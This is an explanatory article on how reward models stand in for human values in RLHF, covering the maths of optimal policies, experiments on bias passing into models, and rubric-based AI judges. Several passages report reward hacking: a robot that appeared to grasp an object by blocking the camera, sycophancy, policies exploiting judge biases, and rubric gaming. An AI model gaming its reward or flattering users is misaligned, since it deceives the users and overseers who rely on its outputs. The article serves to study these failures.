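# Reward models as a proxy for human values, and their influence on the users of language models

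## What is a reward model, and what does it stand in for?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, called a score. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, so that it scores answers of that kind higher. They then use these scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other AI assistants, to give answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers want, which is harder to define. Researchers tend to call what developers want "human preferences" or "human values", often as though the two were the same.

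### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This pretraining gives the model its grammar, most of its knowledge of the world and some ability to reason. It does not make the model a good assistant, because a likely continuation of a text may not be a good answer to a question. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should have information about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

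In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. This teaches the model to follow instructions, but good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there is no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that people often find it much easier to compare two finished answers than to write an ideal one. So developers have the model produce two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. These recorded choices are the preference data.

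Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many different chatbots. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person giving feedback preferred the second answer, but nobody can tell from the record whether this was because of the name, the caveat or the greater length.

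Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model (the base model). They replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then train the result on the preference data.

In the last stage of training, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. A policy trained on the score alone can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting distribution, so the score and the penalty together determine which policy counts as best. The weight of the penalty is called β, and a smaller β means the policy is optimised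 harder for the score.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, using a loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same objective. There is still an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model.

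### How choices become a score

Fitting a reward model takes a rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, with choices, which people make. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for getting scores out of paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The model assumes that

P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

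The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of the difference between the two scores. The predicted chance that people choose the higher-scoring answer is 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 98% when they differ by 4. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

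Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher. The training algorithm changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

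The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions fit the preference data equally well and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. A 4 on one prompt and a 2 on another also don't show that the first answer is better, because the data only compares answers to the same prompt.

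### Where the method came from

The method in its modern form began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognise when done but cannot easily define with a formula. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. One network learned a reward function from their choices, while another learned to act in ways that scored highly on it. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. When fitting the reward function, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

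OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose assistant, InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contract labellers wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. Each ranking covered four to nine answers to a prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set held some 33,000 prompts. The labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. The approach looked attractive in large part because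 people liked the results and it cost little compared with pretraining.

In the same 2022 experiment, the reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. Labellers who produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group who produced none agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers.

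### The chain of stand-ins

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. Several substitutions separate human values from the trained policy, and each can lose something. Considered judgements stand in for values, quick choices between two answers stand in for considered judgements, and recorded labels stand in for those choices. The reward model's score then stands in for the labels, and the policy learns from that score.

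Using judgements about which answer is better to stand in for values has a precedent in economics, where revealed preference theory infers what people want from what they choose. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces both RLHF and DPO to that theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that preferences are not basic, because people construct them out of reasons and values. A preference for one answer no longer contains the reasons that led to it. Some values may also have no common measure. A person who cares about both candour and comfort may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, but a single ranking will imply one anyway. Preferences also differ in importance. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a surface-level preference alike, as feedback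 that goes into one reward signal.

A considered judgement takes time and information, and labellers may have little of either. InstructGPT's labellers judged answers to prompts they had not written, and could not see what the answers were for. Judges can also be misled by a limited view. In the 2017 research, a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. With text, labellers may similarly prefer an answer that looks right when they have no time to check it, or one that simply pleases them. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Labellers' assumptions about the system can also affect their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025)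 reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

Sometimes people rate answers without having an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call such ratings "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers people give to questions on which they hold no opinion. They searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. These are ratings of single answers, which may well be less consistent than choices between two. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.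 They are concerned with contested questions of harm, politics or tact, where a reward model comes closest to expressing values.

Recording a choice loses more information. The labelling form limits what a person can express. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* contrasts a five-point scale that allows a tie with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which had no midpoint and so forced labellers to pick a side. Most developers then reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference. In the 2017 experiments, pairs that people marked as impossible to compare were left out of the data. What a label means also depends on the instructions. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Labellers may also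 interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. To limit costs, most InstructGPT comparisons had a single labeller, so there is no way to tell who would have disagreed.

Fitting the score then forces everything onto one scale. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as can happen when each pair brings a different quality to mind. No three numbers reproduce all three choices. A single scale also hides how strongly people disagree. A gap of 0.4, which predicts a 60% choice rate, fits equally well whether everyone leans slightly towards the first answer or 60% firmly want the first and 40% just as firmly want the second. The reward model also has to extrapolate to answers that nobody ever compared, and its scores for them depend partly on the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Models Inherit Value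 Biases from Pretraining* that reward models are "not a blank slate". The extrapolation can be erratic. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 article in the Interconnects newsletter, shows how a freely available reward model scores a sentence as it grows word by word. "I love to walk" gets −0.385, "I love to walk the dog" gets 2.305, and adding a comma and the word "what" lowers the score to −0.201. Fragments are an unfair test for a network trained on whole answers, and the better companies' reward models were surely steadier, but training does use scores from this kind of model to shape a policy.

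Finally, the KL penalty ties the policy to the model it started from, so the policy keeps that model's habits alongside whatever it learns from the reward model. Optimisation also favours answers that the reward model overrates. A reward model that badly overrates one answer in a thousand might do very well on a test of ordinary comparisons, but the policy produces many answers during training, and the algorithm reinforces those that score highest. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy on such tests "a proxy for a proxy", because developers measure how well the reward model predicts labels but need it to produce a good policy. Companies normally keep their instructions to labellers private, so outsiders can't check whether the finished model reflects them.

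### The argument in premises

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) briefly argues that reward models matter beyond engineering. It describes them as the most direct encoding of human values in AI systems, and warns that distortions in them may spread to language models that serve millions of people. The argument has four premises and a conclusion, which also assumes that an assistant's answers make some difference to the people who read them.

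1. A reward model encodes a valuation. It gives a number to any answer to any prompt, including prompts about what is good, fair or worth wanting, and so ranks some answers above others.
2. That valuation differs from what people value, both because of what drops out along the chain of stand-ins and because of what comes in from other places, such as the base model.
3. Training passes the valuation on. A policy that developers optimise against the score takes on the score's leanings, the mistaken ones included.
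4. The trained models reach a vast public.
5. Therefore the errors of reward models matter at scale: a leaning too slight to notice in one conversation recurs across an enormous number of them.

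## How does a reward score become a model's behaviour?

The third premise is that training passes a reward model's valuation on to the policy. For a given reward score and KL penalty, the best policy has a known mathematical formula. The formula shows how a small difference in score can become a large difference in behaviour, and how the starting model limits this effect. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much of a reward model's leaning the policy acquires in practice.

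### The best policy for a given score

Write π₀(A | x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer A to prompt x, and π(A | x) for the same probability under the policy in training. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, A) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over the answers the policy gives. The KL divergence is the average, over those answers, of log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)). It is zero only when the two models behave identically.

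One policy maximises this quantity:

π*(A | x) = π₀(A | x) · exp(r(x, A) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Combining the score and the penalty under a single logarithm shows why the policy π* is the best one. For any one prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π is π*. Christian and colleagues write the same solution but multiply the score by β instead of dividing by it, so a larger β in their notation means harder optimisation.

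Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes Z(x):

π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x) × exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β)

So training multiplies the starting odds by e raised to the score difference divided by β. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, and the reward model scores A 1 point higher. At β = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4, so the odds on A go from 1:9 to about 7.4:9 and its probability rises to about 0.45. At β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the probability rises to about 0.94. The table gives the results for other starting probabilities, with A still scoring 1 point higher.

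| β | A starts at 0.5 | A starts at 0.1 | A starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.96 |

The setting β controls how strongly training holds a model to its original behaviour. If the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores 1 point higher, then at β = 1 the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the same share of people would prefer that answer. A smaller β widens the split. With a score gap of 0.4, people would divide 60 to 40, but the trained model would divide 88 to 12 at β = 0.2 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.1. A model can therefore almost always give an answer when two in five people would have preferred the other one.

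The last column shows how much the starting model affects the result. An answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand times reaches only 13% at β = 0.2, and would need a score advantage of about 1.4 to overtake its rival. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 may therefore be optimising for reward to very different degrees.

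Real training only approximates this solution. The algorithm learns from answers that the policy produces, so it may never reinforce a rare answer that would have scored well, while it reinforces common answers repeatedly. The research group Geodesic calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer" in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026). In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) likewise describe reinforcement learning for mathematics and coding as amplifying behaviours that the model learned in pretraining.

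### Tendencies that travel with the score

A policy can also pick up tendencies that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. Take any property that one can measure in an answer, such as flattery or a political stance. After a training step, the change in its average level is

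change = covariance(ω, s)

Here, s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplied that answer's probability. If answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability, the trait becomes more common, whether or not it caused the higher reward.

To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the final test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect on its answers. The equation reproduced the measured change to within 0.033. It accounts for changes between saved versions of a model but doesn't forecast them, because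 the covariance shifts during training.

In principle, a reward model that does not score answers on their stance on immigration could still shift a policy's stance on it, if the clearer or more polite answers the policy can produce also lean one way.

### Changing the reward and measuring the policy

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested the third premise by changing the reward, keeping the rest of the procedure fixed, and measuring how the trained models changed. They used a rubric reward, in which a language model scores each of several written criteria and the scores are weighted and combined. The criteria came from the constitution Anthropic published to describe how its model Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned this document into 329 criteria, covering faults such as overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback, and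 the researchers used the 89 most relevant.

The researchers trained three models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model first ranked candidate answers by how well they fitted the constitution, and the researchers chose the baseline weights that best predicted these rankings. They then changed selected weights. Each training prompt had a fixed pool of candidate answers, and the model learned to imitate the one with the highest reward score. The prompts, pools and training settings were the same for every set of weights.

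In the political experiment, the researchers raised the weight on arguing either the conservative or the liberal side and lowered the weight on the other by the same amount. The 2,000 questions covered 25 topics in US politics, with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wordings. The training questions came from 18 topics, and the other seven, which included abortion, guns, climate and religion, appeared only in the final test. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether American liberals or conservatives would like each answer better. As the weight on arguing the conservative side rose, all three models moved steadily in the conservative direction, including on the seven held-out topics. The full range was comparable to the spread among existing open and closed models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that spread.

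The second experiment used requests with two recorded answers, where the more helpful answer was also less safe. Each pool contained both answers, a toned-down version of the more harmful one, and a refusal. The researchers raised the weights on four helpfulness criteria and left the weights on all harm criteria unchanged. The models became both more helpful and more harmful, including on held-out categories such as psychological harm and mental manipulation. Harm rose because the more helpful answers available also tended to be more harmful, which is the mechanism Soubki and colleagues describe. The political and helpfulness weights had largely independent effects, except that rewarding helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal.

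Gaebler and colleagues also found an unintended incentive in Gemma, where the baseline weight on sycophancy was positive although the constitution discourages it. They measured sycophancy by asking each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. A penalty on sycophancy sharply reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The penalty also worked on arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions.

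The gender-bias experiment compared rubric rewards with ordinary neural reward models. The model under test read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Only the name and pronouns showed the person's gender. The researchers added bias by flipping preference labels that went against the stereotype, each with probability q, from 0 (no added bias) to 1 (every label favours the stereotype). They trained five neural reward models on these labels and refitted the rubric reward, then used each reward to select the answers for a policy to imitate.

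With the neural reward models, more bias in the labels led to substantially more stereotyped job recommendations from the policy. The bias also appeared when the policy recommended films to people with male or female names, a task it was not trained on. With rubric rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed. One criterion penalises treating people differently by gender, but none records which gender benefits, so the rubric could not directly reward stereotypes.

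The comparison is somewhat uneven because each neural model trained on 400 pairs from the job task alone, while the rubric reward used 200 of those pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments. That extra clean data may explain part of the rubric's resistance to bias. The finding that bias passes through the neural reward models doesn't depend on this comparison, and it matters more for the third premise.

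The main limit of these experiments is that the models imitated answers selected from fixed pools and never went through live reinforcement learning on their own answers. Repeated sampling from the models had often produced little variety, so the researchers added instructions to get answers with the properties they wanted. Picking the top scorer from such a pool ignores how likely the model was to give that answer without those instructions. In the formula, this resembles applying a very small β to a starting policy that already includes every option. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether live training would lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward.

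Two other experiments did use live reinforcement learning. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the final layer of a reward model so that its score depended less on features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. They then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the original and edited versions using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Policies trained on the edited reward were less wordy and less sycophantic, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the quality of their answers as comparable. Although wordiness is hardly a moral value, the result shows that a reward model's leanings carried over to a policy that wrote its own answers.

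Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, found that a planted preference had only a weak effect on a model's behaviour. To test whether an outside auditor could detect that a company had trained on particular documents, they altered about 1% of the training examples to reward an odd habit, such as a string of emoji, whenever a document contained a hidden trigger. After training with GRPO or with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm that is common in RLHF), a statistical test identified 67% of the affected policies on a question-answering task and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens a reward model's biases instead of amplifying them. Their result needn't contradict the formula, because a model almost never puts a string of emoji in an answer about a document, and a modest score advantage multiplies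 that tiny probability without making it large.

### Evidence that other stages fix most values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through training and concluded that supervised fine-tuning sets most of their values. They began with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At many points during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, adapted from PRISM, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

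Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances substantially and early in training. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, about 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Fine-tuning on it raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model instead on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset with mostly supportive answers, raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely raised its probability of a neutral one.

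The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and a variant called SimPO, using two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the resulting changes in values as minimal, which seems too strong for some of their figures. With UltraFeedback, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate change, and SimPO raised it by 0.27 on climate change. Some of these shifts are as large as the one Alpaca produced during fine-tuning. Still, the models mostly kept the pattern of stances they had after fine-tuning.

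Bhatia and colleagues attribute this stability partly to the preference data. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually differ in style or length but take much the same stance, so they carry little information about values. To test this, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for and one against a position, and labelled the same side as preferred throughout. With this dataset, DPO moved the models strongly towards the preferred side when fine-tuning had already made that side common, but only part of the way when it had not.

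PPO, which uses a separate reward model, barely moved stances on immigration even with this dataset. The probability of support changed by 0.00 when the labels favoured support and by −0.02 when they favoured opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and lowering β did allow larger shifts, as the formula predicts. With DPO, however, lowering β made the shifts smaller. The formula describes training that reaches the optimum, and the DPO runs probably stopped well short of it.

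A follow-up paper, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), varied the mixture of opinions in the training data. It used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The share of training answers that matched the first group's varied from 0% to 100% across 11 training sets. Three pretrained models then went through supervised fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by DPO, GRPO or both. All these routes exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. If 70% of the training answers matched one group's, the model typically gave that group's answer more than 70% of the time. Routes that ended in GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, and models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the mixture in the data.

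The same study also tested whether a model's leaning could be undone. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data restored an even split, however strong the original leaning. DPO on balanced data barely changed the leaning, and restoring an even split required a clear majority of opposing answers. When training included GRPO, some models could not be rebalanced with any mixture of data. GRPO learns from differences in reward between sampled answers, so it learns almost nothing when nearly all of them give the same option.

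There is similar evidence from a commercial system. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Contrary to the team's expectations, the two kinds of model behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe requests, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team does not extend the claim to other companies' models, or necessarily to future versions of Gemini. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked inside models and also found that reinforcement learning changed them little and gradually, mostly in features related to formatting.

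OpenAI, however, has evidence that reinforcement learning can shift values broadly when the reward is about values. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic situations in areas such as health and education, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and risk awareness. Results improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including tests outside the areas used for training, and the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

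### What would reconcile the findings

Differences between the experiments may explain much of the disagreement. Gaebler and colleagues changed a reward that explicitly scored political argument, then used it to select from a wide range of answers without a KL penalty. Bhatia and colleagues mostly used preference data in which stances hardly varied, and their PPO runs included a KL penalty. The formula predicts a large shift in the first case and a small one in the second.

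Gaebler and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, training their policies to imitate answers selected by reward score. So if a study finds that fine-tuning sets a model's values, those values may still come from a reward model that shaped the fine-tuning data. Bhatia's models, for example, became more neutral by imitating WildChat answers. Those answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so the models may have been copying the effects of an earlier reward model.

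Values can pass between models through data that never mentions them. Liu, Xu and colleagues took models with a known political, religious or educational leaning, collected their answers to 5,000 ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved towards their teacher's leaning. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), Google DeepMind reports a related difficulty with Gemini, whose fine-tuning data includes answers written by models. Removing the answers that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning would miss any influence that such data had already had on it.

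To settle more of this, researchers could train copies of one fine-tuned model, with live reinforcement learning, against two reward models that differ in a single valuation. They would first measure how often the starting model gives each kind of answer, then run the training at several values of β. If the two policies differed more as β fell, and differed most on questions where the starting model already gave both answers fairly often, the formula would explain both the strong and the weak results. If the policies stayed similar at the values of β that developers use, a reward model's leanings would have to reach users mainly through the data developers use to fine-tune the next model.

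## What supplies the reward in models deployed in 2026?

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers. In 2026, developers also use several other sources of reward, and DeepSeek no longer uses that kind of reward model at all. The newer rewards are still proxies for human values. When no program can check an answer, a language model may supply the reward by grading the answer against written criteria.

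### The sources of reward

The simplest source of reward is a program that checks the answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with a known solution, and in coding it runs the model's code against tests. The website of Kimi, an assistant made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives mathematics and competition coding as typical tasks that can be checked, and writing a research report as one that can't. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and for agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools. Some image tasks have their own rules. When the model counts objects, for example, the reward depends on how far its count is from the right number.

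Even in mathematics, developers may need a model to grade the work, because a written proof has no final number to compare with a known answer. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how researchers trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra to write proofs. They kept 9,597 problems for which another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, judged one to three of Nemotron's four attempts correct. They then used GPT-5.5 to judge Nemotron's progress.

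Developers traditionally trained a reward model on human choices to score answers that no program can check. This takes many comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models tend to pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting.

An AI judge can replace the human labeller. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model reads two answers and a principle from a written list, the constitution, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, much as they would on human ones. In the original experiments, Anthropic used AI choices for harmlessness and kept human choices for helpfulness.

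In the rubric rewards that Gunjal and colleagues tested, every prompt has its own rubric, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An automatic check is the special case with only one criterion, that the answer matches the known one.

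Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions and compared rubrics with a judge that simply rates each answer from 1 to 10. Their best rubric method had a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. It scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain on HealthBench may come from the model learning to satisfy that judge, a problem that doesn't affect the multiple-choice result.

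Users can also supply the reward. OpenAI, for example, trained ChatGPT partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In 2023, Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* predicted that companies would also learn from users' behaviour, such as closing the tab while an answer is still appearing or clicking for a new one. It compared calling the result a "preference model" to calling TikTok's recommendation system one. The prediction is not evidence that companies now train on such behaviour.

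### What DeepSeek and Moonshot do

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the network that outputs a single number with what it calls a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates answers using rubrics. DeepSeek trains the policy itself both to answer and to judge, and says this needs only a minimal set of human annotations because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. It calls the resulting scores highly robust, but its description of the method includes no figures to support this.

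These rewards train specialist models for different domains. A final model then learns from the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and is trained to bring its probabilities closer to the specialists'. DeepSeek-V4 used this method in place of its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage. A leaning in the reward would therefore reach the public through the specialists, much as a teacher model's political leaning passed to its students in experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues.

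Moonshot also uses generative reward models for general tasks, and aligns them with what it calls "Kimi's internal value criteria". The values it names include helpfulness, relevance, an appropriate level of detail, strict instruction following and the visual appeal of the output. The reward models score coding and search agents as well as chat, in addition to any automatic checks. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to just one. It also trained its newer model with reinforcement learning on general tasks, according to *Kimi K3* (2026).

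So the first premise of the argument needs rewording for these two companies. At both, a language model with a set of instructions scores the answers, and people's choices play a smaller part.

### The judge's leanings and the author's weights

When an AI judge scores the answers, the score condenses that model's approximation of human values, so the judge's blind spots and linguistic habits enter the reward (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). If the policy is also the judge, as at DeepSeek, any bias it already has can affect both its answers and the scores it gives them.

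Several biases in a judge may act at once in ordinary training, which makes their effects hard to separate. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases in a judge and trained policies against it. The policies reliably learned to exploit these biases, and the researchers could identify when the exploitation began.

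Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write the criteria, 7 to 20 for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose a medical question has one essential criterion (tell the user to call an ambulance), one important one and two optional ones. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 1.0 out of 2.3, or 0.43. An answer that meets only the other three criteria scores 0.57, so training would favour the answer that leaves out the ambulance. This ranking follows from the weights and the number of non-essential criteria, even if nobody intended it.

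Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights for a rubric's criteria were brittle. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. The judge then decides how much each criterion counts, and nobody can inspect the weights.

The source of the criteria also affects the result. In another comparison on HealthBench, models trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and models trained with AI-written rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%. AI-written rubrics made without reference answers led to a score of 32.0%, still above the 23.9% from training on a judge's plain rating. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Human preferences can also shape the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026)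 describes using such preferences to train a model to write rubrics, which a larger model then uses to score research reports.

Moonshot's criteria for the earlier Kimi K2 forbade opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, which should reduce flattery. They also discouraged disclaimers and hedging, and Moonshot acknowledged that the model might overstate its certainty as a result.

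### Gaming a rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rechecked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met.

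With the weak judge, all three panel models rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions at the first check and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, or gave credit for something it never stated. They also credited answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

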